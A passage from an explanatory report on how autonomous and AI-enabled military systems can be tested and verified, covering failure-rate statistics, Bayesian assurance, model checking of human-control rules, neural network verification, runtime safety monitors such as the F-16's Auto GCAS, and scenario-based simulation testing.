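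Shift can occur even if every object looks the same as it did in testing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes label shift, in which only the proportions of different objects change. A program that recognises tanks better than ambulances will make more mistakes when fighting moves into a city, because it encounters more ambulances there. Giving a machine a new job can have a similar effect, because a cleaning robot and a delivery robot encounter different things in the same hospital.

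A software update breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that nobody can put an upper limit on how much worse the fault makes the program. In their view, the only way to become confident in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

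Learned software makes this harder. With conventional code, engineers can sometimes show that a change leaves most of the program alone, but retraining a neural network may change all its parameters at once. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that data from earlier versions probably can't support a reliability claim for learned software, because the models are too hard to explain. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and recommends that testing continue after fielding. If developers update a program every month and earlier results cannot be reused, testers have to complete another 5,990 faultless trials every month.

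### The classic results on very low failure rates

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test flight software to the standard that aviation expects. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, about 1.14 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 of them.

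They also considered two shortcuts. In the first, testers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bug removals. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. They calculated that finding the last bug would still take 42 years for a slow system that handles one input a minute, even with tests running at 1,000 times normal speed.

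Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion. They reasoned that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of lasting another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give it only a 9% chance of lasting the next 10,000. They also analysed failure data from a command and control system. As programmers fixed faults, its estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054, but the total testing time rose from 22 times the estimated mean to 70 times.

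Kalra and Paddock compared driverless cars with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show that their rates are acceptable.

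These results set no single limit for weapons. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a simpler and safer design may leave its users more exposed to the enemy. Testing is a practical way to support a claim of 99.95% if each trial uses a stored image, but not if each trial uses a live missile. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever proposing a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that what testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

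### Using evidence from before the trials

Bayesian statistics partly eases this problem by letting an assessor count what was known before the trials. The assessor states how probable different failure rates seemed beforehand (the prior) and updates these probabilities with the results. But when the trials produce few failures or none, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the prior, and an assessor who has to specify a complete prior will probably build in assumptions that nobody can justify.

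Zhao and colleagues deal with this through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car has met a demanding design goal, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. If the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets it needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock's figure for the same level of confidence is 275 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

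The same calculation for the 99.95% claim, with a design goal 100 times stricter than the claim, gives about 1,500 faultless trials for the confident assessor and 10,400 for the doubtful one. The confident assessor needs fewer trials because they start 90% confident and only have to reach 95%. That initial 90% needs justification, and a maker's general confidence in its neural network would not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini had already objected that very strong conclusions need very strong prior beliefs, which must have a scientific basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means.

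The advantage can also reverse once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required 79 billion miles to support a claim that autonomous vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, while the classical method required 5 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more test miles a car with 69 million death-free miles needs when it moves to a new city or gets new software. If the assessor is certain that the change makes the car no less safe, it needs none. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs another 170 million, far more than the original test. It can need more than the original test because that assessment started from a strong belief that the car met its design goal, while the new one starts from the weaker belief that the car is no worse than before.

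More recent work also finds that old evidence counts for much less when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, and they leave updates to future work. The 90% confidence would be harder to justify for a weapon, because an enemy, unlike the weather, adapts to the system it faces.

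### Choosing the trials

Testers can also get more from each trial by choosing its conditions deliberately. In a designed experiment, they vary several features at once in a pattern that lets them separate their effects. Ten features with three possible values each can be combined in 59,049 ways, but 27 well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair of values of any two features three times. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends such methods, which it calls "scientific test and analysis techniques".

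A design this small works if performance depends mainly on single features and pairs of them, and if testers can interpolate between the points they tried. The second condition is doubtful for learned systems. The department's page on AI-enabled systems says that they often change chaotically in response to small variations in input, and that no underlying theory describes their performance envelope. All 27 runs could miss a failure that occurs only when snow, dusk and a half-hidden vehicle are combined. Even if all 27 runs were faultless, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. That limit assumes that the runs had the same mix of conditions as real use, which designed experiments usually don't.

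Designed experiments are better at finding large effects than at ruling out rare failures, which makes them useful for studying operators. An experiment in which forty people each try two displays could well show that one display halves the share of errors they miss, but it could not show that the better display brings that share below 1%.

Sequential testing also saves trials, by letting testers stop as soon as the results are clear. Suppose they want to tell a machine that errs 0.05% of the time from one that errs a tenth as often, with a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict. Under the standard rule, the sequential probability ratio test, they accept the machine after about 6,500 faultless trials and reject it if two errors occur in the first 3,700. Each error postpones acceptance by about 5,100 trials. A good machine therefore needs slightly more trials than under the simple formula,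 but one that errs 1% of the time will usually fail within a few hundred. The testers must fix the rule in advance, because stopping whenever the figures look good raises the risk of accepting a bad machine. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) argues that scenario tests for vehicles still need a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop and how much risk remains.

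Stress testing puts a system under harsher conditions than it will meet in use. If a bridge holds twice its maximum load, engineers can be confident about normal traffic, because strain increases steadily with load. Software doesn't behave this way. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that handles heavy traffic may still fail when traffic is light. They regard stress testing as useful for finding software bugs, but as weak evidence of reliability at best.

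Importance sampling gives stronger statistical evidence about difficult cases. Testers deliberately run more of these cases than would occur in real use, then correct for the excess. In the snow example, they could run half their trials in snow and weight each error in those trials by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. This works only if they know that snow makes up 2% of real use, and if any simulator they use represents snow correctly. Searching for the worst cases, as many simulation studies do, finds failures even faster but gives no failure rate unless the testers know how likely each case is.

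Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible since the classic papers appeared. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this in 2011, but added that the question then becomes whether the simulated test set-up, and the program that marks each result right or wrong, can be trusted. Faster computers do little to shorten trials with operators, who still take as long as before to recognise a helicopter.

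## Formal verification and runtime monitors

Trials only sample what a system does, so an untested case may still go wrong. In formal verification, engineers prove that no behaviour of a mathematical model of the system breaks a stated rule. The proof covers every case in the model, including cases nobody thought to test, and needs no confidence level. The proof applies to the real system only if the model matches that system and the rule expresses what people meant.

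This method works well for some of the rules that keep a weapon under human control, because those rules concern permissions, modes and time limits, which a computer already stores as exact values.

### From a rule to a counterexample

Take the rule that a system never fires unless authorisation is valid and the target lies inside the permitted area. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, the rule is

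G (fire → (authorised ∧ inside))

G means "at every moment from now on", the arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". The formula is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A gun that never fires would satisfy it, so a specification also needs liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For a stop button, one such property is G (stop → F held), where F means "now or at some later moment". A gun that took an hour to stop would still satisfy this property, so engineers would add a time limit.

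A model checker is a program that tests such a rule in every state the model can reach. Suppose a simplified weapon has four yes/no features, giving 16 combinations: whether the link works, whether the commander's authorisation is in force, whether the fire-control computer has an authorisation on record, and whether a target is inside the area. While the link works, the computer's record matches the commander's decision. When the link is down, the record does not change. The computer fires whenever it has an authorisation on record and a target is inside the area.

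The checker starts with a working link and "no" for everything else. It lists the three states that a single change can produce, then the new states that a further change can produce, and continues until it finds no more. It reaches 12 states. In the last of them the weapon fires without authorisation, and the checker returns the path that led there:

1. The commander authorises firing, and the computer records it.
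2. The link fails.
3. The commander withdraws the authorisation, but the message does not arrive.
4. A target enters the area, and the computer fires.

This path is a counterexample, and it shows the engineers what to fix. If they make the computer erase its record whenever the link fails, the model has only eight reachable states and the rule holds in all of them.

The second proof assumes that the computer detects a lost link at once. A real computer would probably wait for several missed signals before treating the link as lost. If it waits two seconds, the commander may withdraw the authorisation during that time, and checking a model that includes the delay will again produce a counterexample. No weapon whose link has any delay can satisfy the rule as written. The rule would have to require instead that the authorisation was valid within, say, the last two seconds, and somebody has to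 decide whether that is acceptable.

The other limit is the number of states. Each extra yes/no feature doubles it, so 50 features give about 10<sup>15</sup>. Model checkers have ways to avoid listing every state, but engineers still have to simplify, and whatever they leave out is a possible difference between the model and the weapon. For example, "inside" is a yes/no feature in this model, but a real computer has to work it out from navigation data and a radar or camera.

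### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Learned perception is hard to verify formally, partly because nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what makes an image a helicopter. Even "avoid collisions with pedestrians" is hard to define formally, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop where 30 participants discussed 11 case studies.

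Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one image and show that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small limit. The leading tools calculate, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values that each part of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for the original answer, such as "helicopter", is above the highest possible score for any other answer, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Such a proof shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

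Neural network verification tools now solve most of the problems that researchers set for them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of this annual competition solved 3,164 of about 3,370 problems in the main track (roughly 94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. On 16 consecutive problems with small image classifiers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the tools that found a counterexample took about 6 to 18 seconds.

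The problems are much easier than recognising targets in a war, as some of the 2026 examples show:

| Network | Size | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 300 neurons, five inputs | Ten rules about which turn the network advises |
| Image classifier (vision transformer) | Two or three layers, about 60% accurate | Same answer if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
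| Indoor object recogniser | Four or six layers | Same answer after tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
| Object detector | Cut-down network, images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object |

The aircraft network is the most encouraging example for verifying weapons. Its five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state a rule for a whole range of encounters. An image has thousands of inputs that don't individually describe the situation, and snow or smoke changes them by far more than 1/255. One set of problems allows larger and more realistic changes by using a second network to generate distorted images of handwritten digits. The proof then covers only the distortions that the second network can generate.

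Provable robustness is also rarer than a correct answer. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but a tool could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for only 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks, the tool did not settle 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 entrants in 2026 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. An unfinished tool had 955 such failures and the winner had one. The runner-up, which its makers wrote with an AI coding assistant in two months, had none. Rounding is also a problem, because computers calculate with limited precision while many proofs assume exact numbers. In earlier competitions the judges allowed a small numerical tolerance, so in principle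 one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. The 2026 rules tightened the check on counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. In the longer term they want tools to produce proofs that another program could check.

### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

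If engineers cannot prove that a complex controller is safe, they can add a runtime monitor that overrules it. In the usual design, the complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each action, and a simple backup can carry out a few safe actions, such as braking. A switch allows each proposed action unless it might put the vehicle in a state from which the backup could not keep it safe. In that case, the switch hands control to the backup. The safety proof then needs to cover only the switch, the backup and the physics of the vehicle.

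The monitor must also be independent enough of the controller that the two don't fail together. In one case study in Farrell and colleagues, a robot that inspects nuclear facilities has a safety system physically separate from its control system. Other monitors only raise an alarm. Researchers working on a robot arm for catching space debris wrote 20 requirements and deliberately introduced faults, which their monitors could detect. The tests also showed that some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not match what the physical hardware could do.

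A barrier function is a way of deciding which actions to allow. The monitor accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as its position and speed. The function *h*(*x*) is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The term *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* would change over time *t* under the proposed command, and *α* is a positive constant that sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. If the system starts in a safe state and every command meets the condition, *h* never falls below zero.

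Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle must stay inside a permitted area. Let *h* be its distance from the boundary in metres and *α* be 0.5 per second. The vehicle may approach the boundary at up to 20 metres per second from 40 metres away, but at only 5 metres per second from 10 metres away. If the controller proposes 15 metres per second when the vehicle is 10 metres away, the monitor reduces the speed to 5.

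The guarantee depends on the physics in the model. To stay within this limit at 20 metres per second, the vehicle must be able to brake at 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can on a dry road. If mud cuts that to 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 67 metres to stop and will cross the boundary. A better barrier function would include the vehicle's speed and its weakest expected braking. It would also subtract the largest expected navigation error from the distance, though an enemy who feeds the vehicle false positions can cause a larger error.

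### The F-16's ground-collision system

Pilots have relied on one such monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It compares an F-16's projected path with a digital terrain map and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant to avoid a crash. It overrules the pilot, who takes the place of the complex controller and may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system.

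The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives an official count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), most recently in July 2020. The article is undated, but it describes tests in the summer of 2022 as still to come. Two other undated sources give higher counts. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

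In some of these cases it is fairly clear what would have happened without an intervention, which is usually hard to know. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

Calculating a success rate requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the number of saves. A full assessment would also count needless pull-ups. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground-collision deaths, but the saves alone cannot confirm that. Before the system was fielded, testers flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if every recovery succeeded and all were independent, the failure rate could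 be as high as 0.19% at 95% confidence.

Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy problem to solve, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent. In 2017 the laboratory successfully flight-tested a version designed to prevent both kinds of collision, but could not field it because it lacked a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions. A monitor that checks whether targets are lawful would be harder still to build, because no map shows which people and vehicles forces may attack.

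### Enforcing a human-control rule

Engineers can place a similar monitor, a simple gate, between a weapon's complex controller and its firing circuit. The gate passes a command to fire only if the recorded authorisation has not expired, the aim point is inside the permitted area by a margin larger than the navigation error, and a signal from the commander's post has arrived within the last two seconds. Otherwise it puts the weapon into a safe state.

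The gate has few inputs, so a model checker can probably cover all its states. The proof stays valid when developers retrain the recognition software, as long as the gate and its inputs stay the same. This is a considerable advantage over trial results.

Engineers still have to decide what the safe state is. Farrell and colleagues use the term "passive safety" for systems that remain safe if they do nothing. A ground-based gun can hold its fire, but a flying drone cannot simply stop. In one of their case studies, a drone that inspects mines retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. In another, a French Army competition for teams of people and robots, guarantees for behaviour such as backtracking autonomously when the link is lost are still an open question.

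If the weapon held fire whenever its link failed, an enemy could disable it by jamming. A commander might prefer the weapon to keep firing until its authorisation expires, but an order withdrawing the authorisation could then have no effect for the rest of that period, perhaps half an hour. A model checker can show that either design follows its rule, but people have to decide which rule to use.

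The gate cannot check whether the commander understood what they approved. If they misread the map, the computer still records the authorisation as valid. Engineers could prove that the display always shows the area and requires confirmation, but only experiments with people can measure how often commanders notice a mistake.

The gate also cannot establish that an object inside the area is a lawful target. An ambulance inside the boundary satisfies the rule just as a tank does. Engineers could add a condition that the object must be a military vehicle, but the gate would then depend on the recognition software, which they could not verify. Even if the software correctly identified a military vehicle, attacking it could be unlawful if the crew were surrendering or civilians were nearby. The gate can still rule out some serious failures, such as firing after the authorisation has expired, if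 its clock and other inputs are correct.

### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

No single method covers the gate as well as the people and surroundings it depends on. Farrell and colleagues describe two ways to combine methods. Engineers can verify each part by the method that suits it best, and link the parts through stated assumptions and guarantees. For example, the navigation unit might guarantee an error below 10 metres, and engineers would assume that limit in the proof for the gate. They can also apply several methods to the same part and compare the results. How to combine these results into one overall level of confidence remains an open question.

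Their example of the second approach is an experiment by Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. A robot picks up a table leg and hands it to a person. It should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers used a formal model, a simulation and trials with volunteers to estimate how often the handover would succeed. In the trials, ten volunteers each did the handover ten times.

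| | Formal model | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | almost 100% | 80% (80 of 100) | 88% (88 of 100) |
| After the researchers revised the models | 88.0% | 87.8% (439 of 500) | no new trials |

According to the first formal result, the robot would have met a 95% requirement for factory use. The researchers found that the formal model had left out the possibility of the robot dropping the leg. The simulation exaggerated this risk because some of its physical values were placeholders, and the robot dropped the leg in about 20% of runs. In a separate test, the real robot's grip failed in 3 of 100 attempts.

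The researchers corrected the formal model in several steps. They first replaced the guessed sensor error rates with measured ones, but the result stayed near 100% because the model let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, which made an occasional false reading almost irrelevant. They then allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, to match how they had counted errors in the trials, and the result fell to 90.0%. Adding a 2% chance of a dropped leg lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

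The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The final formal result is simply the product of four success rates:

0.998 × 0.980 × 0.929 × 0.969 = 0.880

Three of those rates came from the trials that the model was supposed to corroborate. The researchers had also adjusted the simulation by trial and error until its failures resembled those in the trials. A fresh set of trials would have been a better test of both models. The original volunteers were a narrow group: eight of the ten worked in or studied robotics. One person accounted for four of the 12 failures.

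The disagreements were more useful because they revealed the missing grip failures and the misleading treatment of the sensors. The larger simulation also exposed the software crash, which occurred once in 500 runs. At that rate, a set of 100 trials would have about an 82% chance of missing it.

The methods also had different gaps. The robot was supposed to start at restricted speed but did not in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The formal model could not have revealed this because it did not represent speed.

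One requirement, that the robot must not hand over the leg if the person is not ready, resembled the rule for the weapon. The formal model gave a 100% probability that the robot would comply, but the person in the model was always ready. The volunteers were also ready in every trial, so the researchers never saw a false "ready" signal and set its rate in the model to zero. The simulation tested the requirement 53 times without a failure, but it counted a person as ready whenever the sensors indicated it. None of the three methods tested what the robot would do if its sensors wrongly indicated that a person was ready.

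## Scenario-based testing in simulation

In a simulator, testers can send a pedestrian into the path of a vehicle thousands of times without hurting anyone, and they can feed the vehicle's sensors false information. They describe each situation as a scenario, which is a course of events with actors, surroundings and a task. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), many practitioners generate scenarios, simulate them and analyse the results. Testing a whole system this way, rather than one component at a time, requires parameters that describe the system, its surroundings, its task and the expected behaviour, and finding a good set takes considerable effort.

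### From prose to a single run

Much of the method comes from automated driving. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to PEGASUS, a German project on automated driving, and describes four levels at which testers can write a scenario. The table applies these levels to an invented case, an uncrewed supply vehicle that an operator supervises by radio.

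| Level | What it contains | The village crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A structured description in ordinary language | The vehicle drives through a village, an enemy jams its radio link, and a pedestrian steps into the road |
| Abstract | Formal relations that must hold | Jamming starts after the vehicle enters the village, and the pedestrian steps out ahead of it while the link is down |
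| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Speed 10 to 30 km/h, pedestrian 4 to 20 metres ahead, jamming for 10 to 50 seconds |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter | Speed 20 km/h, pedestrian 12 metres ahead, jamming for 30 seconds |

Officers, engineers and lawyers can discuss a scenario written in prose, but a simulator can run only a concrete version with exact values. The scenario also needs pass criteria. For example, the vehicle might have to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, and halt once its link to the operator has been down for 20 seconds, because the operator can no longer stop it.

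In the concrete run, the vehicle travels at 5.6 metres per second. If its software takes 0.8 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and the brakes slow it at 4 metres per second squared on gravel, it stops after 8.3 metres, with 3.7 metres to spare. The pedestrian walks on, and the vehicle sets off again with the link still down. The run might reveal that the software restarts its 20-second count after every emergency stop, a fault that separate tests of braking and link loss would miss.

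Writing every concrete variant by hand is slow. Bartocci and colleagues built a program, RoadLogic, that generates variants from an abstract description in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for driving scenarios. For overtaking, the description requires one car to start 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane and finish 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. A solver divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide and searches for a sequence of moves that fits the description. A motion planner turns the moves into a path that a car could drive. After the simulation, a monitor checks the drive against the original description and rejects it if it doesn't match.

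The researchers tried RoadLogic on seven road scenarios. All ten runs of each scenario matched the description, and most took minutes to generate. But the ten runs differed little, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the old one, and ten nearly identical runs provide little more evidence than one. When the researchers drew starting distances and other values at random, in 50 attempts per scenario, the runs varied much more, but some broke the description and others timed out. A match shows only that the intended overtaking took place, not that the software under test drives safely.

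Language models can help turn prose into a structured scenario. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a developer types a goal, such as testing whether a drone can track a missing person. A language model then drafts a scenario using records of past drone incidents, and a person checks it before the simulation. Such drafts will probably resemble past incidents, which makes them less useful for anticipating new enemy tactics.

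*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes that language models also translate scenarios for different simulators, help analyse the results and suggest what to run next. If a drone loses track of the missing person near dense foliage, during gusts and poor satellite reception, the next run might have stronger gusts or an earlier loss of reception. The design is at an early stage and has no test results. The claim that automation could cut validation effort by 50% to 80% comes from initial interviews with practitioners. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that a language model may invent explanations for a failure.

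### What carries over to defence

The four levels and the practice of defining an operating envelope before choosing scenarios work as well for a village as for a motorway. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise suggests that testers of AI agents in military headquarters first specify a bounded mission envelope, then sample scenarios from it. Without a boundary, nobody can tell how much of the relevant range of scenarios a set of tests has covered.

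Traffic rules are harder to replace. A road scenario can specify that one car is in the lane to the left of another, but a village track may have no lanes. Agrawal and colleagues find that existing scenario languages mostly suit places with well-defined rules and represent wind, currents, animals and degraded satellite navigation poorly. Rules also help testers decide whether a car has passed, since a car that runs a red light has clearly failed, but an armed force has to write its own standard for how close a supply vehicle may pass to a villager.

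Data are also scarce. Car makers can record ordinary traffic to learn how often pedestrians step into the road, and at what distance. Few armed forces are likely to have many recordings of villages under jamming, and recordings from last year may involve jammers that the enemy no longer uses. The ranges in the logical scenario therefore depend largely on expert judgement.

The biggest difference is that an enemy adapts, so a combination of conditions that testers considered one in a million could start happening to the vehicle every week.

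### Choosing among millions of cases

Suppose the village scenario has ten parameters: vehicle speed, pedestrian distance, pedestrian speed, the start and duration of jamming, navigation error, light, dust, road grip and the number of parked cars. With five values each, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, cases. At one minute per run, a single computer would need about 18.6 years to simulate them all, and 1,000 computers would need about a week. Five more parameters would raise the total to 30.5 billion cases, which would take the same 1,000 computers 58 years. The runs would still not test any values between the five chosen for each parameter.

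A pairwise design includes every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. The ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations in all. Each run covers 45 of them, so testers need at least 25 runs, and planning software can usually find a set of a few dozen that covers them all. If every run passes, no two of the tested values are enough to cause a failure. But 50 runs can include at most 50 of the 125 combinations for any three parameters, so they can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Like other designed experiments, they also give no failure rate.

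Random sampling can estimate how often a system fails. Testers sample each condition as often as they expect it to occur in use. If 12 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. This estimate applies to the simulator and the assumed mix of conditions. Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare failures. If one case in 100,000 goes wrong, 1,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including it.

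Search-based testing looks for such failures directly. The program scores each run, for example by the smallest gap between the vehicle and the pedestrian. It then makes small changes to the runs with the smallest gaps and reruns them, until a collision occurs or no change reduces the gap. A test of human control could instead score each run by how far the vehicle drives after the 20-second limit.

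If 200 of 500 runs in a search end in collisions, that 40% is not the system's failure rate, because the search program kept returning to scenarios where collisions were likely. All 200 might be versions of one very rare case. A search that finds no failures is not strong evidence of safety either, because the program may have got stuck far from a failure or used a score that led away from it.

Applying this method to weapons as well as cars is plausible but mostly untested. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, presents OpenSBT, an open-source search program. Its users have tested it on automatic emergency braking in two simulators, in one case with the car-parts maker DENSO. Sofia and colleagues propose replacing braking distance with a measure of how badly jamming or false signals disturb a drone's navigation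 or target identification. They rate the program at 5 to 6 on the nine-step scale of technology readiness, but this is fortiss's assessment of its own tool, based on civilian evidence, and they list jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps. A search program can work with almost any score, so building a simulator that represents an enemy jammer realistically will probably be harder than changing the measure.

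Boundary-seeking tests are used to find the point at which a system starts to fail. With the pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the simulated vehicle stops in time at 25 km/h but not at 30. Testers can halve this range four times, testing the midpoint each time, to narrow the limit to between 25.3 and 25.6 km/h. They could use this result to set a speed limit in the operating envelope. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends concentrating real-world tests at such boundaries.

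Halving the interval works here because stopping distance grows steadily with speed. Recognition software may not get steadily worse as conditions do. It may fail in light dust, pass in moderate dust and fail again in heavy dust. The program then has to sample widely before it narrows the search, and it may still miss a small range of conditions in which the software fails.

### Live, virtual and constructive testing

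Testers can replace parts of a simulation with real equipment or real people. Live testing uses real systems in real surroundings. In virtual testing, real people operate simulated systems, and in constructive testing, both the people and the systems are simulated. In a mixed test of the supply vehicle, the real vehicle might drive across an empty range while its software receives data about simulated pedestrians and a real operator watches from a console. The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

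The value of a simulation as evidence about human control depends heavily on whether the operator is real. If a programmer assumes that operators press the stop button 2 seconds after an alert, a million constructive runs will show what happens when operators take 2 seconds, but not whether they do. Virtual testing, with real operators, can measure their reactions, but at six runs an hour one operator completes only 48 in an eight-hour day. Constructive simulation can usually run faster than real time, but not with some autonomous decision software, which works realistically only at normal speed.

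The guidebook's Joint Digital Autonomy Range process alternates between large numbers of simplified tests and small numbers of accurate ones. Applied to the supply vehicle, it might go as follows:

1. Testers start with one component, such as the camera and the software that recognises people, and run it through a large batch of simulated cases.
2. They set aside conditions in which it easily succeeds or is already known to fail, since more tests there would teach them little.
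3. They repeat the most informative cases more realistically, with real hardware or people.
4. If the results agree, they add components or widen the conditions and start again, until they are testing the whole vehicle.

If the results disagree, the cause is usually a flaw in the simplified model or its assumptions. Testers then repair the model and rerun the large batch. The digital range is a shared collection of test tools, validated models and reference software, which programmes can reuse if their vehicles use a common software framework. The guidebook leaves details of the available resources to future editions.

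This process is weakest where testers decide which conditions to set aside, because that decision relies on the simplified model. If the simulator makes dust look more transparent than it is, the recognition software will pass easily, and testers may never try it in real dust. They can guard against this by also running some accurate tests on conditions drawn at random from the "easy" group. By the formula for faultless trials, 29 such tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that group is below about 10%. That limit is loose, but the tests would expose a badly wrong simulator.

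### Checking the simulator

A small error in a simulator can make a dangerous setting look safe. The simulated vehicle braked at 4 metres per second squared. If real gravel allows only 3, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within 12 metres falls from 25.6 to 23.1 km/h. A vehicle that passed the simulated test at 25 km/h would hit the pedestrian at about 11 km/h on that gravel.

To validate a simulator, testers compare its results with those of the same cases run in reality. The guidebook calls for comparing the spread as well as the average. Suppose a vehicle stops in 8.3 metres on average both on the track and in the simulator, but the standard deviation is 1.5 metres on the track and only 0.3 metres in the simulator. If stopping distances are normally distributed and a pedestrian is 10 metres away, the real vehicle would hit the pedestrian in about 13% of cases, while the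 simulated vehicle would practically never do so.

Testers should also examine the differences between simulated and real results case by case. A simulator may get the average stopping distance right only because it underestimates the distance on wet ground and overestimates it on dry ground.

Something similar happened in Webster and colleagues' table-leg experiment, where the first simulation overstated how often the robot dropped the leg and understated other failures. The difference between the simulated and real robots' overall success rates could have been due to chance, so anyone who compared only those rates could have judged the simulator reasonably accurate.

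Simulators differ from reality in many other ways. The guidebook's examples of this "reality gap" include real-world uncertainty and the behaviour of other agents. Two simulators may even calculate an object's rotation differently, which makes them harder to link in one test. The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulators, so that a developer's goals do not influence the evaluation.

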